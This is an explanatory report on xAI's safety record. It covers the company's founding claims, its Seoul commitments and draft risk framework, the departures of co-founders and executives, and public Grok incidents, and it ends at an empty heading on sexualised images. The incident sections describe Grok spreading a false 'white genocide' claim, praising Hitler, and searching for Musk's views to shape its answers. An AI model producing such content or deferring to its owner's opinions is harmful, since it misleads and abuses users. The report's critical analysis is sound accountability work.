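# Departures from xAI and Criticism of Its Safety Practices

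## What is xAI, and what did it say about safety?

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 with eleven co-founders. It develops Grok, a family of AI models, and the chatbot of the same name, which people use on the social network X and in a separate app. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. The business now goes by the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, though most of the events that made its safety record a public issue happened while it was still xAI.

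Elon Musk founded xAI as what he said would be a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). All eleven co-founders had reportedly left by 28 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). The company had already drawn criticism for releasing Grok 4 without the safety report that its competitors usually publish (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Fortune, 2025). How fair that criticism is depends partly on what xAI had promised and whether those promises included dates and numbers.

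### Founding and stated mission

Musk registered a firm named X.AI Corp in Nevada in March 2023 and announced xAI to the public on 12 July, so accounts of the founding give either month. ThePrint's *Elon Musk launches AI firm xAI*, a Reuters report from the launch, listed him as X.AI Corp's sole director. The founding team had twelve members: Musk, Igor Babuschkin (who became chief engineer), Jimmy Ba, Zihang Dai, Kyle Kosic, Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen, Toby Pohlen, Christian Szegedy, Tony Wu, Greg Yang and Guodong Zhang. *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’* (McBride and Metz, 2023) reported that most of the team had worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind.

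When xAI launched, Musk had been warning about AI for almost a decade. According to IndustryWeek's *Musk Launches xAI to Rival OpenAI, Google*, he had called it "our biggest existential threat" and compared moving too fast to "summoning the demon". Nolan dates his public warnings to 2014 and adds that he campaigned for stricter regulation. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked developers to pause work on the most advanced systems for at least six months. He registered X.AI Corp the same month, so he was preparing to enter the field while asking others to hold back. In April, according to Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Launches AI Startup xAI* (2023), he said he would launch his own AI, called TruthGPT.

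Musk's explanation partly concerned OpenAI, which he had co-founded in 2015 and whose board he had left in 2018. He came to believe it had strayed from its original goals, and he accused ChatGPT of political bias and irresponsibility. (He later sued OpenAI over the alleged change of mission, and a jury rejected the claim in May 2026.) In an April 2023 interview that Engadget quoted at the launch, he said he wanted a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that "hopefully does more good than harm". The goal stated on xAI's website was to understand the true nature of the universe.

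Musk also argued that such an AI would be safe. Instead of explicitly programming morality into its models, xAI would try to build a "maximally curious" AI. He reasoned that a system bent on understanding the universe would find people worth keeping, because "humanity is just much more interesting than not-humanity". Dazed (2023) objected that curiosity does not rule out destruction, since human beings are intensely curious about nature and have still cut down rainforests and wiped out species. The argument also concerns the motives of a superintelligence that Musk expected within five or six years, so it gave xAI's engineers nothing to measure before they released a chatbot.

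Kosic, who had come from OpenAI, gave a different reason for the company to exist. In a public audio discussion two days after the launch, he said that "the biggest danger of AI is monopolization by a couple of entities". On this view, a new competitor makes the field safer just by existing. That is in tension with the pause letter, since another well-funded laboratory also has a reason to release quickly, and Musk said in the same discussion that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

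xAI did bring in an outside specialist. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation best known for a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. DailyAI's *Elon Musk unveils mysterious new venture xAI* (2023) reported that the team would work under his guidance, which probably overstates the role. Hendrycks himself wrote on launch day that he was "excited to help advise on AI safety", and neither he nor Reuters described any power to hold back a release. He kept his post at the Center. He was still xAI's safety adviser in February 2026, according to Observer (2026), after Ba, the co-founder who had led safety work inside the company, resigned.

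### Ownership and names

xAI has changed hands and names several times. In March 2025 it merged with X, formerly Twitter, in a deal that valued the combined company at $113 billion, as Observer reported. A parent company, XAI Holdings, then owned both businesses, and it carried billions of dollars of debt by the time SpaceX stepped in, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 in an all-stock transaction that put xAI's value at $250 billion and its own at $1 trillion. SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time in June 2026. It had told investors in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended registration statement for the offering, that it would be a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has most of the votes, and that it would rely on exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance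 rules. Musk had said in May that xAI would stop being a separate company, and on 6 July it took the name SpaceXAI, as Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reported. That name lasted about three months. On 4 October Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported Musk's announcement that the business would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for the term "Super Intelligence". By 28 October the company was running a sales programme under the names SpaceX Super Intelligence and SpaceXSI, which Kovar (2026), in *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*, described.

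### The vocabulary of safety testing

Developers build a model such as xAI's Grok in two broad stages. They first train it on a very large body of data, then put it through post-training, which shapes how it answers and what it refuses. One example of post-training is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, such as those for step-by-step instructions for mass violence.

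The operator can also steer a finished model with a system prompt, standing instructions the model receives before any user's message. Changing the prompt is quick because it requires no retraining. In July 2025, for instance, xAI found that Grok 4 responded to the question "What do you think?" by searching for Musk's views and aligning its answer with them. Nolan reported that the company edited the prompts to stop this.

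Guardrails are the training, instructions and filters that keep a model from producing harmful output. A filter might be a separate program that checks each question about chemical weapons before the model answers it.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. According to xAI, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their specialities, while the best language models of January 2025 reached 35.4%. A high score gives the developer reason to investigate further and add guardrails, though it does not prove that the model could guide a novice through making a weapon.

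Developers publish such results in a system card, or model card, which normally accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, limits and dangers. If testing showed that a model could help users create a biological weapon, readers would expect the system card to report that result and the safeguards the developer added in response. A risk management framework is more general. It sets out in advance which severe risks a company will test for and what results it will accept, for all the models the framework covers.

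### The promise made in Seoul

xAI's first formal safety promise came in May 2024, at an international summit on AI in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, xAI among them, had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. The British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives 21 May 2024 as the date of publication, and AGORA's copy of the commitments (2024), an archived text, preserves the wording.

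Each company's central promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to define thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it had chosen them. It also had to set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold. In the extreme case, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

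The companies' promise about public reporting was much looser than their promise to publish a framework with thresholds. They committed to report their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to be open about how they carried out the other commitments, except where openness would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. The text does not mention system cards and sets no date for reporting on a particular model. In July 2023, several leading AI companies had made a more specific pledge to the White House to publish reports for every major release that went beyond the state of the art, but Nolan pointed out that xAI did not publicly join them. A critic who accuses xAI of departing from industry practice therefore has a stronger case than one who accuses it of breaking an explicit promise to publish system cards.

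### The draft framework of February 2025

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft. xAI (2025) dated the eight-page document, a *Risk Management Framework*, 10 February 2025, and limited it to "future models not currently in development". The draft therefore covered no Grok model that the company had already released or was then building.

The draft divides severe risks into malicious use and loss of control. For malicious use, xAI concentrated on requests that could foreseeably contribute to a catastrophe. It defined a catastrophe as an attack with weapons of mass destruction, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, that kills more than a hundred people or does over $1 billion of damage. It proposed no test for hateful or abusive output, for which Grok became notorious later that year. For loss of control, xAI conceded that its plans were "not yet fully developed" and named two possible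 kinds of test. MASK measures how often a model lies, by comparing its answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to say something false. The other kind would estimate a model's preferences, such as whether it favours outcomes that give it coercive power over others.

xAI used the letter X as a placeholder for thresholds, with an example beside it, and wrote that it would set the malicious-use thresholds in a future version.

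| Test | What it measures | xAI's example threshold | Comparison score in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory skills in virology | 15% | 22.1% average expert; 35.4% best models |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous knowledge in biosecurity | 65% | 82.2% GPT-4 |
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | Repairing altered laboratory protocols | 50% | 79% human experts |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol | 20% | 38.4% average expert |
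| Cybench | Professional-level hacking exercises | 30% | 35% leading model |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous knowledge in cybersecurity | 50% | 55.3% GPT-4 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | below 50% | none |

Wherever xAI gave an existing model's score on a malicious-use test, its example threshold was lower than that score. A new and more capable Grok would be unlikely to stay under such a limit unless its guardrails made it refuse the questions. xAI seems to have intended this, since it treated scores within the thresholds as the sign that safeguards were adequate. Passing would then show that Grok refuses when someone asks directly, but not that it lacks the knowledge. The example threshold for MASK was more lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed.

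xAI also kept some room to release a model that exceeded a limit. It wrote that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risk on a particular benchmark, and gave the case of a model with strong hacking skills that helped defenders more than attackers. The reasoning is respectable, because the same skill finds a weakness whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it. But the draft contains no procedure for deciding when the exception applies, and the Seoul commitments had asked for explicit processes at exactly this point.

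In the draft, xAI wrote that it would let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. It also wrote that employees had whistleblower protections if they took concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. The company intended to name a "risk owner" responsible for reducing the risk in each major area.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, announced on 19 February 2025 that most of the Seoul signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully met the commitment (press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025). xAI's draft supports this finding. Its thresholds are placeholders and it exempts every current model, so outsiders cannot check whether the company has kept within its limits.

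xAI had given itself a date for doing better. "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months," it wrote in the draft, which put the deadline at 10 May 2025. That day passed without a new version, as The Midas Project pointed out and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. Press coverage described the missing document as a finalised framework, although xAI had promised only an updated one, and some of it placed the draft's release at the Seoul summit, which had taken place nine months earlier. Neither slip affects the main point. Even a generous reading of the deadline gains xAI only ten days: xAI (2025) reissued the draft on 20 February with the same three-month wording and a new exception for information that anyone can easily find online. The version that replaced it, from xAI (2025), carries the date 20 August 2025, more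 than three months after the original deadline and six weeks after the release of Grok 4.

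## Who left xAI, when, and what did they say?

In July and August 2025, while xAI's updated safety policy was overdue, four senior people left the company: its finance chief, its head of legal, the chief executive of X, and co-founder and chief engineer Igor Babuschkin. Two other co-founders had already left. The remaining eight left between 20 January and 27 March 2026, seven of them after the SpaceX takeover. The table lists the eleven co-founders and four executives, with the reasons they gave in public.

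| Name | Role at xAI | Left | Reason given | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Engineering infrastructure lead | April 2024 | None | OpenAI, technical staff |
| Christian Szegedy | Research scientist | Last week of February 2025 | None; "on good terms with the team" | Chief scientist of Morph Labs, then founder of Math Inc. |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025 | To start a firm that funds AI safety research | Babuschkin Ventures |
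| Greg Yang | Researcher | 20 January 2026 | Lyme disease | Informal adviser to xAI |
| Tony Wu | Head of the reasoning team | 9 February 2026 | "time for my next chapter" | Not announced on leaving |
| Jimmy Ba | Head of research and safety | 10 February 2026 | To "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture" | Not announced on leaving |
| Toby Pohlen | Founding member | 26 February 2026 | None; planned to rest | Not announced on leaving |
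| Zihang Dai | Founding member | Week of 9 March 2026 | – | Epochal |
| Guodong Zhang | Head of image generation | 12 March 2026 | – | Chief executive of Epochal |
| Manuel Kroiss | Head of pretraining | March 2026 | – | Epochal |
| Ross Nordeen | Technical program manager | 27 March 2026 | – | – |
| Linda Yaccarino | Chief executive of X | July 2025 | – | – |
| Mike Liberatore | Chief financial officer | July 2025 | – | Business finance officer at OpenAI |
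| Robert Keele | Head of legal | August 2025 | Time with his children | – |
| Haofei Wang | Head of product engineering | By February 2026 | – | – |

### The first three co-founders to go

Kosic went back to OpenAI in April 2024. *One of the original employees at Elon Musk’s xAI has left* (Mathews, 2024) made the move public two months later, citing his LinkedIn profile for the date. OpenAI confirmed his return, but neither Kosic nor xAI answered Mathews's questions. xAI was then raising $6 billion, and its slides for investors had featured him prominently as a founding member who worked on automation and distributed computing, which spreads one job across many machines. His return to one of the largest laboratories is surprising because he had warned about monopolisation at xAI's launch, and he made no public statement that might explain it.

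Szegedy, who had spent more than a decade at Google, wrote on X that he had left xAI in the last week of February 2025. He added that he was on good terms with the team and that xAI had "a bright future". Neither remark explains why he left, but his next jobs may offer a clue. He became chief scientist of Morph Labs, which Observer calls a "superintelligence cloud company", and in September founded Math Inc., a startup that works on AI for mathematics. (Observer puts more than a year between the two moves, but its dates allow about seven months.) He seems to have stayed friendly with his old colleagues. When Wu resigned a year after him, Szegedy replied that working with Wu had been "one of the most cherished privileges of my life".

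Babuschkin mattered more to the product, since he had a reputation as the main developer of Grok. He left in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), while Observer dates his exit to July. Fortune (2025) described the firm as focused on AI safety, but Observer mentions only AI research and startups. Observer's roster doesn't mention an interest in safety for any of the co-founders who left.

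### The executives

Yaccarino ran a social network, Liberatore ran the finances and Keele ran the legal department, so their jobs were not closely tied to training and testing Grok. All three left within about six weeks of one another.

Yaccarino, who had run X since before its merger with xAI, left in July 2025. Nolan reported in February 2026 that the company had still not replaced her. Nolan's article also describes Grok's posts praising Hitler on X in the summer of 2025, but it does not connect them to her departure and gives no reason for it.

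Liberatore joined xAI in April 2025 after almost nine years at Airbnb and earlier jobs at Intel, eBay and PayPal. xAI was then spending heavily on data centres around Memphis, and according to Verdict he played a key part in raising the money, including $5 billion of debt that xAI took on in June. The company raised another $5 billion by selling shares, nearly half of them to SpaceX. In mid-July he approved the purchase of a right to run transmission lines beside an inactive power plant in northern Mississippi, and he left before the end of the month.

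His exit became public only on 3 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported it, followed by Bloomberg Tax's *XAI’s CFO Leaves Musk’s AI Venture Three Months After Taking Job* (2025). Less than two weeks later he started at OpenAI to oversee billions of dollars of spending on AI infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires xAI’s Former CFO After Abrupt Exit From Musk’s Firm* (2025). Orland's *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder* (2026) says he stayed for 102 days of "120+ hour weeks", or about 17 hours a day with no day off. The workload may well explain why he left, but none of these accounts includes a reason in his own words.

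Keele, who joined as xAI's top lawyer in May 2024, gave family as his reason for leaving. In early August 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn and X that he did not see his two toddlers enough and could not keep "riding two horses" (Loizos, 2025, *xAI’s legal chief steps down after whirlwind year*). He also wrote that there was "daylight between our worldviews", meaning his and Musk's, but in the same sentence he praised Musk's "vision, commitment, and smarts" (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Musk’s xAI Names Former Rocket Scientist New Legal Affairs Head*). No other executive in the table came as close to a public disagreement with Musk. Keele did not say what the disagreement was about, and it could have been politics, management or AI, so it cannot count as a complaint about safety unless he says more.

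The legal department kept losing people after that. Lily Lim, a privacy lawyer, took over from Keele and left within months. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s Boring Company, xAI Get In-House Legal Overhaul* noted that her replacement, Burnham, was the company's third top lawyer since the summer. Raghu Rao, a senior lawyer who oversaw commercial legal work, also left. Orland lists Wang, the head of product engineering, among the executives who had left by February 2026. Wang's reasons would be more informative than most because product engineering is closer to Grok than law or finance is, but neither Orland nor Nolan reports any.

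### Yang, Wu and Ba

Yang announced on 20 January 2026 that he was stepping down because he had Lyme disease. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) quoted his statement, in which he said he had probably caught it long before but had not noticed symptoms "until I pushed myself hard building xAI and weakened my immune system". *xAI cofounder is taking a step back* reports that he had months of unexplained fatigue before the diagnosis and wanted to "go founder mode on my health". He remained an informal adviser to the company. His statement is some evidence of how hard people worked at xAI, but he did not discuss the safety of its models there.

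Wu and Ba left within a day of each other, a week after the SpaceX deal. Wu posted late on Monday 9 February, American time, which explains why Hindustan Times' *Tony Wu quits xAI, becomes fifth co-founder to leave Elon Musk-led company* says he resigned on Tuesday. He had been in charge of the models' reasoning abilities and reported directly to Musk. "I resigned from xAI today," he wrote, adding that he would miss the people, the "warrooms" and the battles they had fought together. He thanked Musk for "believing in the mission".

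Wu came closest to explaining his departure when he wrote that it was "time for my next chapter", in an era when "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains and redefine what's possible". Orland took the words about a small team as a possible hint that Wu found xAI too large. That is plausible, but Wu may instead have been advertising his next venture, which he did not name. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) judged from his warm thanks to Musk that Wu's exit probably had nothing to do with the fake nude images that Grok had recently been producing. The thanks are weak evidence, because people usually thank their employer in a farewell post, whatever they think of it.

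Ba's departure bears more directly on safety because he had led xAI's research and safety work. He was also one of xAI's best-known scientists. He had studied under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto and co-written the 2014 paper on Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network during training that almost every AI researcher has used. On 10 February he wrote that it was his last day. He said xAI's mission was to "push humanity up the Kardashev tech tree", a reference to a scale that ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use. He thanked Musk and promised to stay close "as a friend of the team".

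Ba then predicted "100x productivity with the right tools" and wrote, "Recursive self improvement loops likely go live in the next 12mo," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Leadership Shakeup Deepens at xAI as Two Co Founders Exit*, which reproduced most of the post. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Ba immediately added that it was "time to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture". In machine learning, a gradient shows which way to adjust a model so that it makes fewer mistakes, so Ba was saying that he wanted to rethink his direction. He expected 2026 to be "insane" and probably the most consequential year yet for the human species.

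Ba expressed no fear when he predicted, as he left xAI, that self-improving AI would arrive within a year. The sentence before the forecast is about productivity, and he did not say that xAI was unprepared. The forecast could still be read as a warning, because Ba was responsible for safety at xAI and many safety researchers fear that self-improving AI would escape human control. Daily Sabah's *Exodus grows as 2 co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign* observed that neither Ba nor Wu had said why he was leaving. It also relayed a Financial Times report of tensions over demands for better models, on which Ba did not immediately comment.

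The February exits may not all have been voluntary. On 11 February, the day after Ba's post, Musk wrote that a change in the company's structure had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people", but he did not name them. Wu had written that he resigned, while Ba wrote only that it was his last day. Most press accounts, including *xAI co-founders Jimmy Ba, Tony Wu join exodus from Musk's AI startup* (Arroyo, 2026), treated both departures as voluntary.

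### The last five co-founders

*Elon Musk's xAI Loses Half Its Founders As Toby Pohlen Steps Down* (Sen, 2026) reports that Pohlen, an engineer who had spent more than six years at Google DeepMind, announced his exit late on Thursday 26 February. He summed up his time as "Three years, thousands of PRs, and a million jokes". (A PR, or pull request, is a code change that a programmer submits for colleagues to review.) In other parts of the post, quoted by Business Today (2026), Pohlen told his colleagues that "no one burns the midnight oil better" and thanked Musk for teaching him about "execution, speed, and product perfectionism". He planned to sleep more than eight hours, write down what he had learned and only then think about what to do next. Like Yang, he strongly suggested that the hours were long, but he did not complain about them.

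The March departures are much less well documented. Capacity based its report of Dai's exit on other media accounts, and at that point Zhang had only told colleagues that he planned to leave. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that Zhang then announced his departure on Thursday 12 March. He had overseen image generation, the part of Grok that had drawn government scrutiny over sexual images of people who had not consented to them. Haotian Liu, who worked closely with him, also left. The coverage does not connect either man's exit with the scandal.

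That left Kroiss and Nordeen. Kroiss, who led pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, told people in March that he was leaving. Nordeen, a former Tesla manager whom Business Insider described as Musk's "right-hand operator", left on Friday 27 March, and The Next Web published the news the next day. Both departures became public through press reports, which did not give either man's reasons.

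Zhang, Dai and Kroiss launched a startup called Epochal on 24 November 2026, according to *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million* (Faisal, 2026). Zhang is its chief executive and put in $100 million of his own money. Its first product lets AI agents browse the internet as it stood on a chosen past date, so that they can practise predicting events without seeing how they turned out. Faisal describes a forecasting business, with no stated connection to AI safety. That three of the last four co-founders went into business together suggests they wanted to build something of their own, though they may have formed the plan after leaving.

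### How many others left

Employees outside the founding team also left. By 11 February 2026, Nolan had counted at least six researchers, besides Wu and Ba, who had announced their departures in the previous few weeks. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported that about a dozen senior engineers had left. Two later, larger counts measure different things.

Fast Company's *Inside the xAI exodus* (24 April 2026) found that more than 80 people had left "in recent months", including the co-founders, AI engineers and program staff. The phrase "have left" could cover both resignations and dismissals, and "recent months" gives the count no clear starting date.

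The Information, relying on several people with knowledge of the moves, counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had worked on the Grok models and left after the takeover. Its total excludes the co-founders and includes layoffs and firings as well as voluntary departures. Some went to Meta or to Thinking Machines, another AI company. The two counts must overlap, so adding them would count many people twice, and neither shows how many people chose to leave.

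According to Orland, xAI had 1,200 employees in March 2025, but 900 of them were "AI tutors", who help to train the chatbot. The company reportedly laid off about 500 tutors that September, many times more people than The Information counted. The Information's count would not include them because it covered researchers and engineers. Without the tutors, xAI had about 300 employees, some of whom worked mainly on X. Fifty departures from that group would be one in six. The true share may be lower, since xAI may have hired more engineers over the following year, but it is still a large loss for a laboratory that depends on a small number of specialists.

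Vahid Kazemi, an engineer who had worked on audio models, explained his departure publicly, writing that all AI laboratories were "building the exact same thing, and it's boring". He told NBC News that he had regularly worked twelve-hour days, including holidays and weekends. He was more openly critical than any of the co-founders, and his complaints were about creativity and working conditions.

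### How many gave safety as a reason

Of the fifteen people in the table, only Babuschkin publicly gave AI safety as a reason for leaving, and he said he wanted to support work on it. None of the fifteen complained about safety at xAI in their reported parting words. These figures do not cover xAI's specialist safety staff or Devin Kim, an engineer who accuses the company of firing him for raising safety concerns.

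Former employees did make such complaints anonymously. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* relayed two interviews from The Verge. One former employee said that many people at the company had grown disillusioned with its lack of safety standards and with Grok's focus on sexual content. Another said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." The count excludes both because readers cannot tell who they were or how much of the safety work they saw.

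The polite tone of the signed farewells is weak evidence that the people leaving were content. Keele had once recruited lawyers to xAI by promising that "equity is compelling", and anyone who still held shares while SpaceX prepared to go public had a financial reason to keep criticism private.

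## What went wrong with Grok in public?

Most people who left xAI said nothing about Grok's behavior, but the chatbot's posts on X were public. Five episodes between May 2025 and January 2026 drew wide criticism. Their causes included bad instructions from xAI, bad tendencies the model had picked up in training, and xAI's decisions to offer something risky. A company can catch bad instructions by reviewing every change to them and find bad tendencies by testing a model before release, but neither helps much if its leaders have already decided that they want the product.

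| Date | Episode | Main failure | 2025 departures that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | Unprompted claims of "white genocide" | Instructions | Yaccarino, Liberatore, Keele, Babuschkin |
| 8 July 2025 | Antisemitic posts, "MechaHitler" | Instructions and training | Yaccarino, Liberatore, Keele, Babuschkin |
| From 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions | Training | Liberatore, Keele, Babuschkin |
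| July 2025 | Sexualised companion characters | Product choice | Liberatore, Keele, Babuschkin |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Mass production of sexualised images | Product choice | None |

Szegedy left in February, before all five incidents. Yaccarino announced her departure on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts and before users noticed that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's views. The image scandal began at the end of 2025, so it cannot explain any of that year's departures. The dates show only what each person could have known when they left.

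### "White genocide" in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling X users about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. It did this even when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and the episode lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The claim of genocide is false. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people".

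When one user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, SpaceDaily reported. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is usually poor evidence because models often invent these accounts, but this one turned out to be partly right.

xAI explained itself on Thursday night. At about 3:15 that Wednesday morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt for Grok's replies on X, according to the statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values. One edit to that prompt could affect answers about baseball as easily as answers about South Africa.

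xAI also admitted that the person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether a junior employee evaded a sound process or someone senior ignored it. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an episode in February, so a single lapse is a less convincing explanation.

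xAI promised three changes. It would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not alter them without review, and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock. The prompts soon appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These were sensible remedies for a secret edit to a prompt. They did not settle every question about Grok's answers that month, though. Grok had also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

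### "MechaHitler" in July 2025

A worse failure followed on Tuesday 8 July, when Grok's account on X posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk had announced a few days earlier that an update would "significantly" improve Grok's answers, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI apologised late that Friday. It wrote that the root cause was "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", in the statement reproduced by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). "Upstream" here means the software that prepares a request before the language model sees it. When somebody tags Grok on X, that software puts together the model's instructions and the material it should answer. The update had brought in "deprecated" code, which is old code that programmers mean to stop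 using, and this made Grok susceptible to what other people had posted, including posts with extremist views.

Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that the old code included instructions, one of which was "You tell it like it is", and that the update caused Grok to refer directly to users' existing posts. A language model writes by predicting what should come next from all the text it is given. If that text includes a string of antisemitic posts and an instruction to be blunt, a blunt antisemitic reply becomes much more likely, so Grok could praise Hitler without anyone at xAI telling it to.

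The code was live for 16 hours. xAI froze Grok's account on Tuesday evening, but people could still talk to the chatbot privately. It then removed the code and said it had "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse", meaning its engineers had reorganised the software surrounding the model.

xAI stressed that the faulty code was "independent of the underlying language model". That is fair as an account of the trigger, but it leaves out the model's part in what followed. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that he was not surprised. Developers first train these models on unfiltered text from the internet, he said, and the changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. A model with firmer refusal training would probably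 have declined to praise Hitler even with extremist posts in front of it, so the episode exposed a weakness in the model as well as in the code.

In May, xAI promised tighter review and round-the-clock monitoring. Less than eight weeks later, a bad update reached the public and stayed live for most of a day, which raises doubts about those safeguards. Publishing the system prompt was not enough either, because code elsewhere could change what the model received.

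### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 late on Wednesday 9 July, one day after the MechaHitler posts. By Friday, users had found that the new model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The data scientist Jeremy Howard was the first to document this. He asked about Israel and the Palestinians, and 54 of the 64 citations that Grok provided concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

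Others could easily repeat the result. In *Grok*, the programmer Willison (2025) described paying $22.50 for a month's subscription and getting the same behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported, and it searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict. Willison conceded that this was an "obvious gotcha question" but pointed out that the search had still happened. Users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reported that a question about the best type of mango produced none, so the behaviour seems to have been confined to controversial subjects.

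No one seems to have instructed Grok 4 to do this. Its system prompt did not mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources that represented all sides. Willison suggested that the model "knew" xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and drew its own conclusion. xAI gave a similar explanation, saying the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and so looked for the company's.

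That makes it a failure of training, or at least of the testing that should follow training. xAI would have found nothing wrong by reviewing the prompt. But it could have found the problem before release by asking Grok 4 a few contested questions and reading its reasoning log, as outsiders did within two days.

xAI fixed it by editing the prompt anyway. Willison (2025) found the relevant change on GitHub, a new line that begins "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". The company announced that the searches had stopped. The underlying tendency could still return in situations that the new line fails to cover.

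The same repair also fixed a problem that stemmed from the previous week's incident. Grok 4 has no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the internet, found the jokes about its predecessor and answered "MechaHitler". xAI had removed the faulty code by then, but the posts and the publicity were still online.

### The companion characters

Also in July 2025, xAI launched "companions", animated characters that users can talk to in the Grok app. The best known is Ani, a sexualised cartoon woman who flirts with paying subscribers like a character in a Japanese dating game. The flirting was a deliberate feature rather than a malfunction. Musk personally oversaw Ani's creation, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Russian by Ferra.ru's *Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025).

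The investigation also reported that xAI trained the character on recordings of female employees' faces and voices, which the company required them to provide as a condition of the job. The agreement they signed let xAI use their likenesses commercially with no time limit, and some of the women worried about where the recordings would end up. This is mainly a labour and privacy complaint, but it suggests that staff had little power to object to a product Musk wanted.

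Outside pressure had more effect. In October 2026, the British communications regulator Ofcom announced that the company had stopped Ani and other companions from holding sexually explicit conversations with users in Britain. The change accompanied measures to protect children from pornography on Grok. It applies only in Britain, and Ofcom announced it more than a year after Ani's release, though the company may have made it earlier in the year.

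xAI's parent reportedly discontinued the companions project in September 2026. The claim comes from a New York Times report relayed by IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), which could not verify it. It may mean only that development stopped. Ofcom wrote a few weeks later that it would go on monitoring the restrictions on the companions, which would make little sense if the characters had vanished.

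### The sexualised images

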